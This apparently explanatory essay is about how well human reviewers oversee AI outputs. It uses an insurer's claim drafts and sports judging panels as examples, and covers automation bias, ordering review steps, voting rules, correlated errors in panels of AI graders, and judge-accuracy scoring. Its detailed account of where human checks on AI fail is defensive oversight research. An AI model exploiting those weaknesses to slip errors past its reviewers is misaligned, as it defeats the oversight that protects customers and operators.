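### How far experts agree about AI outputs

Even careful experts often disagree about which of two AI outputs is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) used 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research to estimate that humans would match the experts' choice 77% of the time. The best AI model matched it 60% of the time. Guessing would match it 50% of the time, so the human rate is only slightly more than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The human rate is close to the agreement among the raters who helped train InstructGPT.

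Figures like these depend on how researchers treat close calls, as with the tolerance around the strike zone. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) asked people with relevant expertise to compare chatbots' answers. On first answers, two people agreed 81% of the time when the researchers left out ties, but only 63% when they included them.

If every pair has a right answer and two equally good experts make independent mistakes, each would need to be right about 87% of the time, not 77%, for them to agree on 77% of pairs (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). If they tend to make the same mistakes, their accuracy could be much lower. And on some pairs there may be no right answer, because one expert values a safe, modest proposal and the other a risky, ambitious one. More training won't resolve that kind of disagreement, so the organisation has to decide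 which quality it wants more.

Pass marks for reviewers also have to be realistic. If experts match the reference answers 77% of the time, a 90% pass mark will fail most of them, and those who pass may mainly be good at guessing the preferences of whoever wrote the answers.

### Criteria that change during grading

A rubric for AI outputs is hard to finish before grading begins. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use a tool for grading language model outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading also changed their criteria. They added new ones when they met unexpected kinds of error and reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model tended to produce, which the researchers called criteria drift. A study of nine people using one tool cannot show how common this is, but the problem is easy to recognise because few people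 can list every way a text might go wrong before reading examples.

Some of this drift is useful learning, but it means a grader's standard may change within a week. The insurer could let a few experienced reviewers revise the rubric freely while grading a first batch of drafts, then freeze the wording, give it a version number and have everyone grade that batch again. Later changes should come at set times, and reviewers should regrade the same standing sample at each one so that the insurer can tell whether grades changed because of the rubric or the AI.

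The first batch must contain enough errors. Suppose one type of error makes up 5% of the insurer's wrong drafts, or 20 of the 10,000 drafts it produces each week. A random batch of 200 drafts has about a 67% chance of containing none of them (0.998^200). The people writing the rubric should therefore add known mistakes from complaints and earlier audits. They will still miss some, which is one reason officiating bodies keep casebooks of rulings.

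### Whether detailed rubrics leave out what matters

Critics argue that detailed rubrics produce agreement by replacing the important question with an easier one. Two reviewers can easily agree that an insurer's letter quotes a policy clause, gives a figure and offers a right of appeal, but the letter may still be based on a misreading of the customer's claim. If the insurer dropped the harder question of whether the claim was misread, reviewers would agree more often, but their reviews would be less useful.

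Skating has made a similar trade-off. The ISU no longer lists originality as a criterion for its programme marks. According to the handbook, skaters cannot always do something new in every programme, and originality can show in any of the three marks. This is reasonable, and creativity is still among the merits for spins and step sequences. But judges can overlook originality more easily when it is not a separate criterion.

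The strike zone supports the critics in another way. MLB had a detailed written definition, and when it automated something close to that definition, players found some of the calls strange. Their reaction was evidence about the rule as well as the machine. The league would have missed this evidence if it had scored early versions only on how closely they followed the written definition.

Abandoning rubrics would not remove the problem, though. Reviewers without a written list still have criteria, but nobody else can see them, and an applicant or customer cannot dispute them. Baseball umpires, for example, customarily gave star batters a smaller strike zone for years under an unwritten rule.

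It is better to keep an overall judgement beside the list, as skating judges do when they mark the whole programme as well as each element. The insurer's reviewers could record whether they would defend the decision to the customer before they complete the rubric. If a draft satisfies every line but the reviewer would not defend it, either the reviewer is mistaken or the rubric lacks a line. A second experienced reviewer should read those drafts, because the insurer is most likely to find gaps in its rubric there.

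## Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer

A reviewer's overall judgement is worth more if it is recorded before they see the AI's answer, as well as before they fill in the rubric. In gymnastics, the 2009 women's Code of Points similarly barred panel judges from seeing one another's scores, according to *Is the Quality of Judging in Women Artistic Gymnastics Equivalent*. American college judges also score alone, and the chief judge calls them together if their scores are far apart, as College Gym News' *Judge's Inquiry* (2022) explains. Most people who review AI, by contrast, start from the AI's answer. The hypothetical insurer's reviewers, for example, open a finished draft and look for mistakes.

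### Conformity among judges

Some sports have let judges see their colleagues' marks after each performance, a practice called open feedback. Boen, Vanden Auweele and colleagues tested its effect on 27 certified judges in *The impact of open feedback on conformity among judges in rope skipping* (2006). They randomly divided the judges into panels of up to five, and every panel marked the same 30 filmed performances in two blocks of 15. Some panels had feedback in both blocks, some in neither, and others in only one. In the first block, judges who had feedback gave marks closer to those of the rest of their panel.

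In an experiment of the same design, 23 Flemish gymnastics judges marked 30 vaults, and feedback again narrowed the spread of marks. Once the feedback stopped, the rope skipping judges no longer conformed, which suggests that they had mainly wanted to avoid standing out. The gymnastics judges kept conforming, which suggests that they had been unsure of the right mark and had learned their colleagues' standard. If reviewers learn from an AI in the same way, hiding its answer after they have read its drafts for months may not fully restore their independence.

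Judo is a closer parallel to AI review. The referee gives a score first, and two judges of lower status must publicly correct it if they disagree. In another experiment, 20 Flemish judges scored one set of 11 ambiguous clips knowing the referee's score and another set without knowing it. They departed from the referee's score at least 10% less often when they knew it. A person reviewing an AI's draft is in much the same position, because they have to correct something only if they disagree.

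Hiding marks may not be enough if judges are rewarded for agreeing. *Calibration and Conformity Bias in Gymnastics Judging*, a doctoral project that began in 2021, is studying whether calibration before a competition and changes to how judges are evaluated can reduce conformity. An insurer that scored reviewers on how often they agreed with the AI would give them a reason to guess its answer even when they couldn't see it.

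### Why shared errors matter

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, gives a formula for the errors that get past a check. Let b be the chance that the AI makes an error on a particular case, and t the chance that the reviewer misses it. The average share of cases in which an error gets through is then:

E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

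The first term on the right is the rate to expect if the AI and the reviewer fail independently. The covariance is positive when the reviewer tends to miss errors on the same kinds of cases where the AI makes them. Some covariance is unavoidable because some cases are hard for everyone. Seeing the AI's answer first may increase it, because the reviewer may adopt the AI's assumptions.

The insurer's AI produces 400 wrong drafts a week. If reviewers miss 20% of them, 80 wrong decisions go out. If they miss 40% because they have adopted the AI's assumptions, 160 go out. To detect this, Ghanem would divide the reviewers' miss rate on the AI's own errors by their miss rate on errors planted by someone else. If they missed 40% of the AI's errors and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio would be 2. Ghanem predicts a higher ratio when reviewers see the AI's answer first, but presents this as a hypothesis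 to test.

### How often people accept wrong answers and reject right ones

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. However, the researchers had simulated the product, and radiologists might soon stop trusting a real one that was wrong so often.

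In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 cases to 101 US radiologists, using real output from GPT-4. When GPT-4 offered a single wrong diagnosis, the radiologists' answers matched it 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether its explanation was right. When it ranked five possible diagnoses and put a wrong one first, their answers matched that one 63% to 80% of the time. Some of the radiologists might have made the same mistakes without GPT-4.

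In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimate before seeing the AI's. Across 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 are 7% of all assessments, so the rate among assessments with wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

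People also reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the general public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. This matters when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians had the right diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time unaided and 57.5% with AI help, while GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore prevent some errors but cause others.

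### Whether explanations help

An explanation can help a reviewer see where an AI went wrong. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Part of that gain may come from better diagnoses, because GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without it. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. It was not significant on the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, but this comparison leaves out cases where AI support made a larger difference.

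Other experiments are less encouraging. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasoning made people more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants agreed with an AI's parole decisions 58.9% of the time without explanations about fairness and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

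Some of these differences may be due to the effort needed to check an explanation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. A link to the relevant policy clause meets that condition, but a paragraph arguing that a claimant was probably negligent may take as long to check as it would take to answer the question without it.

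The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so required extra work. An insurer that lets reviewers approve a draft with one click but requires a written reason for every change therefore encourages them to approve.

### The false-assurance argument

Evidence of this kind supports an argument against relying on legal duties such as Article 14. Ben Green, a public policy scholar, argues that laws requiring people to oversee government algorithms assume that people can do so effectively, which the evidence does not support. Green thinks such a duty can do harm by reassuring an agency that a flawed system is safe to adopt and by making it easier to avoid responsibility when the system fails. Naito cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame without having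 real control. Green would require agencies to show that their proposed oversight works before they adopt a system.

Requiring a person to approve an AI's work doesn't ensure that they check it. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026, *Usable Is Not Enough*) built an AI tool for literature reviews that stops at three points until a researcher approves its work. After using it for about 15 minutes, 35% of 63 users reported high trust in its summaries without further human checking. This was a survey after a brief trial, so it doesn't show how they would treat a real review. Naito also cites evidence that patent examiners searched less and granted more patents when promotions left them less time for each application. Those patents were less likely to be valid.

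The reply to Green is that oversight can work if the organisation meets certain conditions and checks that it does. Ghanem proposes seven conditions and a way to measure each.

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Competence: the reviewer can do the task unaided and keeps practising | Share of planted errors caught without AI help |
| Time: the reviewer has longer than a competent person needs | Median review time against time available; length of the queue |
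| Information: the evidence, its origin and the AI's uncertainty are at hand | Missing fields in decision records |
| Judgement first: the reviewer records a view before seeing the AI's | Share of decisions with such a record; how often the two differ |
| Vigilance: the reviewer meets planted errors and varying reliability | Catch rate over time; override rate against the AI's error rate |
| Independence: the reviewer is outside the team that builds or runs the AI | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest |
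| Authority to halt: the reviewer can stop the system in time | Time taken to stop it in drills |

Ghanem would not treat approval by someone who falls short of these conditions as oversight at all.

The override rate is a simple first test for the insurer. A reviewer who reads 250 drafts in a week will see about ten wrong ones. Someone who catches 80% of errors would have about a 0.03% chance of changing nothing all week, so a week without a change is strong evidence that the reviewer isn't checking. A normal override rate is much weaker evidence that the reviewer is checking, because changing 4% of drafts at random would produce the same rate.

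Article 14's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough. Ghanem cites Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that complacency affects experts as well as novices and resists training and instruction. Incentives may help more. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice almost stopped saying they didn't know. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants admitted ignorance somewhat more often, relied on the AI less and overrode it more.

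Ghanem's list is an untested proposal for software security. Ghanem also concedes much of Green's case by giving no credit for a reviewer whose performance nobody measures. For high volumes of reversible actions, Ghanem expects carefully auditing a sample to catch more errors than requiring approval for every action, but this is also untested.

### Three ways to order the work

| Procedure | Main cost | Main ways it can fail |
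|---|---|---|
| The reviewer sees the AI's answer first | Some checking time for each case | The reviewer adopts the AI's assumptions |
| The reviewer judges first, then sees the AI's answer | The reviewer must do the task and then compare answers | The first judgement is careless, or the reviewer abandons a correct one |
| The reviewer and the AI judge separately, and someone else compares the answers | A full second decision, plus time to settle disagreements | Most disagreements are the reviewer's mistakes, and errors that both make go unnoticed |

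*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the first two procedures in a randomised trial with 70 doctors. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on diagnostic cases, and those who answered before seeing it and then revised scored 82%. The difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Answering first added 57 seconds to an average of 631 seconds per case. The added time was 92 seconds when the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions.

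The trial is evidence against requiring reviewers to judge first in every case. But the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so relying on it more would tend to raise a doctor's average score. The insurer's AI is already right 96% of the time, and its reviewers are there to catch the other 4%, so the procedure with the best average score won't necessarily catch the most errors.

Older experiments by Buçinca and colleagues found that people over-relied on AI less when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the methods that reduced over-reliance most were also frustrating to use. But *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

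A reviewer who answers first still has to decide whether to switch when the AI's answer is different. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had been least confident in their own and 36% of the time when they had been most confident. Answering first therefore offers less protection against deferring to the AI when the reviewer is unsure.

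Reviewers who never see the AI's answer can't switch to it, but they will often disagree with it. Suppose each claim needs only a yes or no, a reviewer working alone is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. On 10,000 claims, the two would disagree 1,320 times, with the AI wrong in 360 cases and the reviewer in 960. Both would be wrong on another 40 claims, which nobody would notice. If the insurer always took the reviewer's answer, its errors would rise from 400 to 1,000, so it needs a third person to settle the disagreements. That person should see both answers without knowing which came from the AI.

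The AI's answer also has to be independent of the reviewer's. Everett and colleagues told their system to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it had not. So the insurer should generate the AI's answer before the system receives anything the reviewer has written.

If deciding a claim from scratch takes 15 minutes, compared with six to check a draft, separate judgements on every claim would take 2,500 hours a week, not counting time spent settling disagreements. Separate judgements on 500 claims would take 125 hours. The insurer could choose those where a mistake would be hard to undo, plus a random sample of the rest.

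### When reviewers cannot produce their own answer

Judging first helps little when reviewers can't do the task unaided. They will often be unsure of their answer and switch to the AI's, so recording a guess takes time without adding much protection. Even qualified reviewers can lose the skill if they only check drafts, which is why Ghanem recommends scheduled practice without AI. If nobody available can do the whole task, reviewers may still be able to answer part of it, such as whether the policy was in force. If they can't, the organisation should not count their approval as a safeguard.

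When an output is too long to reproduce, such as a 60-page report, a reviewer can still note what a sound version must contain before opening the AI's. For a large insurance claim, that might be the relevant clauses, the disputed facts and a rough range for the payment. They could also work through one randomly chosen part in full. For code that controls logins or encryption, Ghanem would have reviewers form a view before reading the AI's reasons for writing it that way. This reduces the influence of a persuasive explanation, but the code itself may still look convincing. Reviewers who make notes in advance may also check only those points and miss an error they had not expected.

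## Combining the marks of several reviewers

The simplest way to combine several people's separate judgments of a case into one decision is to average them. If the judges' errors are independent, the noise in the average falls with the square root of the number of judges, so using four judges instead of one halves the noise, and using sixteen cuts it to a quarter. Averaging does not reduce any bias that the judges share, however many there are.

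*National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018) estimates that a judge's execution mark for a men's routine deserving 9.0 is typically off by 0.15. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) of an average of such marks, first with noise alone and then with an invented bias of 0.10 that every judge shares.

| Judges | Noise only | Noise and a shared bias of 0.10 |
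|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.106 | 0.146 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0.057 | 0.115 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.101 |

The figures assume that judges can't see one another's marks and conform to them.

### Panel size by stakes

FIG bases the minimum number of execution judges in artistic gymnastics on the importance of the event. The Olympics, world championships and World Cups that serve as Olympic qualifiers need seven. Continental championships and other World Cups need five, most events in the next group need four, and the smallest international tournaments need two. According to the table, going from seven judges to two nearly doubles the noise in a gymnast's score. Organisers of a small event may use a larger panel if they can find the judges, but no panel may be larger than the Olympic one.

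The number of difficulty judges is two at every level. They mostly answer questions of fact, where a third or fourth opinion adds less.

Larger panels have drawbacks besides the extra judging time they require. Heiniger and Mercier advise against them for all-around finals, in which gymnasts compete on every apparatus, because FIG already picks the best judges it can find and the next ones on its list may be less accurate. With a larger panel, more judges would also be marking gymnasts from their own country, and judges would have more chances to trade favours.

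### What dropping the highest and lowest marks does

Figure skating drops one of the highest and one of the lowest marks and averages the rest, a calculation statisticians call a trimmed mean. Suppose nine judges give a programme 8.00, 8.00, 8.25, 8.25, 8.25, 8.50, 8.50, 8.75 and 8.75. The computer drops one 8.00 and one 8.75 and averages the other seven to get 8.36.

If the ninth judge gives 10 instead, the computer drops the 10 and the result is 8.43. A plain average would have risen from 8.36 to 8.56, so trimming removes more than half of the effect. But the ninth judge could also get 8.43 by giving 8.75, the same mark as two other judges. Trimming therefore limits how far one biased judge can move the result, but the judge can reach that limit with a mark that doesn't stand out.

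By switching from the lowest possible mark to the highest, the ninth judge can move the result by at most the spread of the other eight marks divided by seven, which here is 0.75 ÷ 7, or about 0.11. Training that brings honest judges' marks closer together therefore also reduces how far a dishonest judge can move the result.

Trimming one mark from each end gives little protection against two judges acting together. If the ninth judge and one of those who gave 8.50 both give 10, the computer drops only one of the tens. The result rises to 8.64, an increase four times as large as one judge could achieve alone.

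Dropping more marks helps with this, and dropping all but the middle one gives the median. If nine judges' marks follow a bell curve, one judge's greatest possible influence is about a quarter smaller on average with the median than with dropping one mark from each end. But the median discards information, so the median of nine marks is about as noisy as the average of six. Heiniger and Mercier recommended heavier trimming, or even the median, for all-around finals, where judges often have to mark competitors from their own country. They acknowledged that the median would produce more ties in a single routine, but argued that a shared gold medal is better than letting a biased judge break the tie.

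### National bias

Heiniger and Mercier measured national bias at 21 competitions by comparing each judge's mark with the panel's median. In men's artistic gymnastics, judges gave compatriots an average bonus of 0.43 times the normal judging error, rising to 0.68 times for the top eight in finals. For those finalists, the bonus was worth 0.06 to 0.15 points, about a tenth of all the deductions a judge would make. They also found a bias in women's artistic, aerobic and rhythmic gymnastics, but not in trampoline or acrobatic gymnastics.

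National averages hid large differences between individual judges. Some judges had a bias two or three times as large as an average judge's total error. South Korea had one of the highest average biases, but it also had good judges. Heiniger and Mercier found no significant tendency for judges to mark down a compatriot's closest rivals.

In finals on a single apparatus, FIG kept judges from marking gymnasts from their own country in all but 4 of 740 performances. In all-around finals, 330 of 1,990 performances had a judge from the gymnast's own country. Removing those judges' marks would have changed the ranking in 42% of the all-around finals, but the medallists in only one.

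Because the median contains any bias that most of the panel shares, this method can make a judge who marks correctly look biased. Heiniger and Mercier advise reviewing the video before acting against a judge on this evidence.

### Vote trading and anonymous marks

In vote trading, a judge marks up another country's competitor in return for the same favour later. Heiniger and Mercier cite the economist Eric Zitzewitz, who found evidence of vote trading in figure skating, where judges reinforced one another's national bias. In ski jumping, however, other judges partly offset a colleague's bias. Zitzewitz linked this difference to how each sport selects its judges. He also found that skating judges' bias grew with the importance of the event.

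Skating's best-known case came at the 2002 Olympics, when a Russian pair beat a Canadian pair. Amid allegations of vote-swapping, an investigation found a French judge guilty of misconduct, according to AP, and the Canadians received gold medals too. Two years later the sport replaced its scale, on which 6.0 was the top mark, with the present system, which awards points for each element.

Skating also stopped publishing which judge gave which mark. The reasoning was that judges couldn't sell their votes if they couldn't prove how they had voted, and that national federations couldn't punish judges without knowing their votes. But secrecy kept journalists and statisticians from checking whether judges favoured their compatriots. In *Does transparency reduce favoritism and corruption?* (2014), Zitzewitz found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel grew slightly after the reforms.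 Skating changed other rules in the same period, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of anonymity, but it gives no sign that anonymity worked. The sport went back to publishing names with marks in 2016.

An organisation reviewing AI outputs can hide a reviewer's name from the team that built the system, and from anyone else who might reward or punish a particular decision, and still give auditors the full record.

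### The 2026 Olympic ice dance dispute

People could examine the closest judging dispute of the 2026 Winter Olympics in detail because the marks were public. Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France won the ice dance with 225.82 points, 1.43 ahead of Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States. The French couple outscored the Americans by 0.46 in the first programme, the rhythm dance, and by 0.97 in the second, the free dance.

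The complaints centred on the French judge, Jézabel Dabouis. According to The Express Tribune's *Winter Olympics judge faces rigging claims after ice dance gold score dispute* (2026), her free dance marks alone would have given France 137.45 and the United States 129.74. The next table, calculated from the ISU's official score sheet, shows how far ahead each of the nine judges had the French couple in that programme. A minus sign means the judge had the Americans ahead.

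| Judge | French lead |
|---|---|
| 1 (France) | 7.7 |
| 3 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 |
| 2 | –0.7 |
| 7 | –1.3 |
| 8 | –3.7 |
| 5 (United States) | –4.1 |

Judge 4 had the Americans ahead by about 0.02, so five of the nine judges preferred them. According to Olympedia, a database of Olympic results, total points decide the event, not a majority of judges. Under a majority rule, the French judge's margin of 7.7 would have counted for no more than judge 4's 0.02. The drawback of a majority rule is that it also ignores how much better an honest judge thought one couple was.

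The skating union defended the result, saying that a range of scores is normal, that it had "full confidence in the scores given", and that dropping the highest and lowest scores for each element reduces the impact of outliers (Reuters, *Olympics-Figure skating-ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash*, 2026).

The score sheet shows why the last point is weak. Of the 24 marks the French judge gave the two couples in the free dance, only one, for the Americans' presentation, fell outside the range of the other judges' marks. On the twizzles, a series of travelling turns in which Cizeron made a visible mistake, she gave +3, and two other judges gave +4. Her gap of nearly eight points came from many small differences that mostly favoured the same couple, and trimming each element separately does very little to reduce it.

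Trimming helped the French couple slightly. They won the free dance by 0.97, and a plain average of all nine judges' marks would have put them about 0.7 ahead. The difference arose partly because the computer discarded the lone zero that judge 4 had given their twizzles.

Whether the French judge decided the gold medal depends on which marks are removed. These results come from applying the same trimming to the remaining judges' marks.

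| Marks removed | Result |
|---|---|
| French judge, free dance only | France wins by about 0.4 |
| French judge, rhythm dance only | France wins by about 0.5 |
| French judge, both programmes | United States wins by about 0.5 |
| French judge in both programmes and American judge in the free dance | France wins by about 0.3 |

AP reported that the Americans would have won without the French judge's score, but that is true only if her marks are removed from both programmes. According to Olympedia's lists, she and four other judges sat on both panels. In the rhythm dance, where the ISU's sheet lists her as judge 5, her marks put the French couple nearly six points ahead. If each programme had had an entirely different panel, no judge could have influenced the result twice.

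The last row matters because she was not the only judge to favour her own country. The American judge gave Chock and Bates their highest free dance total. The Spanish, Italian and Canadian judges did the same for couples from their countries, as a commentary republished by arroznegro.club noted and the score sheet confirms. KFGO, summarising an analysis by the sports business site Sportico, reported that 30 of 36 judges in the short programmes at these Games favoured their compatriots. The average bonus was 1.93 points in the short programmes and 3.34 in the long programmes.

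Still, the French judge's gap was unusually large. It was 7.9 points from the average of the other eight judges' gaps, while the American judge's was 5.4 points away in the other direction. AP also reported that at an earlier competition the French judge had placed the French couple only narrowly behind the Americans in the free dance, despite two deductions, one for a fall. None of this can show whether she intended to help them or simply preferred their skating.

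NBC Olympics attributed the gap in the rhythm dance to a separate decision by the technical panel, which had lowered the level of the Americans' pattern dance after a review. On the score sheets, the element's base value was 0.75 points lower than the French couple's, a difference of more than half the final margin. Averaging the judges' marks more fairly would not have changed that difference.

The union's later response focused on how it selects judges. *ISU Congress 2026* (Slater, 2026) reported that the union would choose panels for the next world championships using rankings of judges' past accuracy, consistency and fairness, and that it planned no major structural changes to the rules before 2030.

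### Assigning reviewers at random

An insurer's reviewers may be lenient with a certain kind of customer or with drafts from a system that their own department built. The insurer should therefore exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, then assign each draft at random to one of the remaining qualified reviewers. FIG's rules similarly provide for a draw among the judges who attend the meeting before each phase of a competition.

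Random assignment spreads a harsh reviewer's decisions across all kinds of claim, so that no group of customers bears most of them, though it doesn't make the reviewer less harsh. It also stops anyone who wants a draft approved from choosing a lenient reviewer, and it makes reviewers easier to compare later, because they will have seen a similar mix of cases. For this to work, a rejected draft must not simply go back into the draw. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors, every new draw gives a wrong draft another 20% chance of approval.

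### How many reviewers, and what rule

When reviewers approve or reject drafts instead of marking them, the insurer needs a voting rule rather than an average. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of the 400 wrong drafts in a week and wrongly rejects 5% of the 9,600 right ones. The table compares three rules, first with independent mistakes and then with a shared blind spot, where 40 of the wrong drafts contain an error that no reviewer would notice. In both cases, each reviewer misses 80 wrong drafts in total.

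| Rule | Wrong drafts approved, independent mistakes | Wrong drafts approved, shared blind spot | Right drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80 | 80 | 480 |
| Majority of three | 42 | 52 | 70 |
| Three reviewers, any of whom can reject | 3 | 40 | 1,369 |

The majority rule reduces both kinds of mistake. Letting any reviewer reject a draft catches far more errors, but it also sends back about one correct draft in seven. That may be acceptable when approval could cause serious harm and a rejection means only a short delay. With the shared blind spot, however, this rule loses most of its advantage, because the other two reviewers miss the same errors as the first.

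The insurer does not have the staff time for three people to review every draft. At six minutes a review, that would take 3,000 hours a week instead of 1,000. It can save some of that time by asking two reviewers first and a third only if they disagree, which gives the same decisions as a majority of three. On the figures above, the first two would disagree on about 1,040 of 10,000 drafts, so the total would fall from 30,000 reviews to about 21,000.

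It would save even more by following FIG and matching the size of the panel to the stakes. One reviewer could handle most drafts, and the panel of two with a possible third could handle, say, the 200 largest refusals each week. That would add about 22 hours of work. Claims that depend on a fact in a database wouldn't need a panel, even if they were large.

Some disagreements should not go to a vote. If two reviewers read the same policy clause differently, a third reviewer's vote settles the claim but leaves the clause unclear, and the next panel may decide a similar claim the other way. The insurer should record why reviewers disagreed and send repeated disagreements to whoever maintains the rubric.

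### Panels of AI graders

Using AI systems as extra reviewers is much cheaper, and an organisation could run nine of them on every draft. Whether nine are better than one depends on how far their errors are correlated. If every pair of graders has the same error correlation ρ, then n graders reduce noise only as much as this number of independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, nine graders are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of graders can be worth more than two. With a correlation of 0.2, nine are worth about 3.5.

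*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. The AI scores were also higher, averaging 7.3 for a GPT reviewer and 6.1 for a Claude reviewer, compared with 4.3 for humans. Adding more scores from the same AI reviewers would not bring the average down to the human level.

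These correlations can't go straight into the formula because they measure agreement between scores, not between errors, and two accurate reviewers would also agree with each other. Human scores are noisy too, which would keep their correlation with AI scores low even if the AI reviewers were right. But the written reviews suggest that a second AI review gives an editor little new information. On 60 papers, AI reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did, and the AI reviewers asked the same generic questions about very different papers.

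Baumann and colleagues also tested how well average scores predicted which papers the conference accepted. When an accepted paper was compared with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher human average about 82% of the time and the higher AI average about 71% of the time. This comparison somewhat favours the human reviewers, because the conference used their reviews to make its decisions.

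Using different models or instructions may make AI graders' errors less alike, but the eight GPT-4o set-ups in Yorke's study still gave the same wrong answer on many questions. The insurer can check for this by having the graders review drafts whose errors it already knows. Suppose two graders each miss 20% of those errors. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss the same 4%. If they both miss the same 15%, the second grader catches only another 5% of the errors, and the insurer would do better to spend the money on a different kind of check.

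Trimming the marks of a panel that mixes humans and AIs requires care. If eight AI graders miss the same flaw in a draft and the one human reviewer notices it, the human's mark will be the lowest of the nine, and a trimmed mean will discard it. A lone low mark from a qualified person should therefore prompt a second look at the draft.

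## Measuring how accurate each reviewer is

The weight a lone low mark deserves depends partly on the record of the judge who gave it. FIG has been developing a tool for keeping such records, the Judge Evaluation Program, since 2006. Some of its early mathematics was unsound, so Mercier and Heiniger rebuilt the program with FIG and the watchmaker Longines. FIG uses the results to choose judges for major events, to give judges feedback and, occasionally, to uncover cheating.

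### How gymnastics scores a judge

The program has to compare judges who have marked different gymnasts on different apparatus. An error of 0.3 is more forgivable on a poor parallel bars routine, where there are many faults to add up, than on a nearly perfect vault. The calculation allows for this in four steps:

1. Take the median of all the marks for a performance as its control score (c). Where reference judges, the superior jury or a later video review also gave marks, include those.
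2. Subtract the control score from the judge's mark (s) to get the error.
3. Divide the error by σ(c), the typical spread of judges' errors on that apparatus at that level of performance. The result is the marking score for the performance, m = (s − c) ÷ σ(c).
4. Square all of the judge's marking scores, average the squares and take the square root. This root mean square is the judge's overall score, M.

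Mercier and Heiniger estimated the spread from about 118,000 marks for 18,000 performances at the 21 competitions in their data. They grouped performances by control score, calculated the standard deviation of the judges' errors in each group, and fitted a curve:

σ(c) = α + β × e^(γ × c)

The constants α, β and γ differ between apparatus. The spread generally shrinks as the control score rises. On some apparatus the curve would reach zero before a mark of 10, so the program never uses a spread below 0.05. For artistic gymnastics as a whole, the curve typically differed from the measured spread by only 0.015 points, compared with 0.1 for the smallest deduction a judge can make.

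Here is the calculation for one judge and three routines, with invented figures:

| Control score | Judge's mark | Error | Typical spread | Marking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 7.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 | +1 |
| 8.5 | 8.3 | –0.2 | 0.2 | –1 |
| 9.5 | 9.7 | +0.2 | 0.1 | +2 |

The squares of the marking scores are 1, 1 and 4, which average 2, so the judge's overall score is √2, or about 1.4. A perfect judge would score 0, and one with typical errors would score 1. Squaring stops generous and harsh marks from cancelling out and makes large errors count for more. Squaring also hides the direction of the errors, but the plain average of the marking scores, here +0.67, shows it.

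A judge's overall score is imprecise until the judge has given many marks. If errors follow a bell curve, a judge whose true score is 1.0 could get a score from about 0.5 to 1.5 in a final with eight gymnasts. After 1,000 routines, the range narrows to 0.96 to 1.04.

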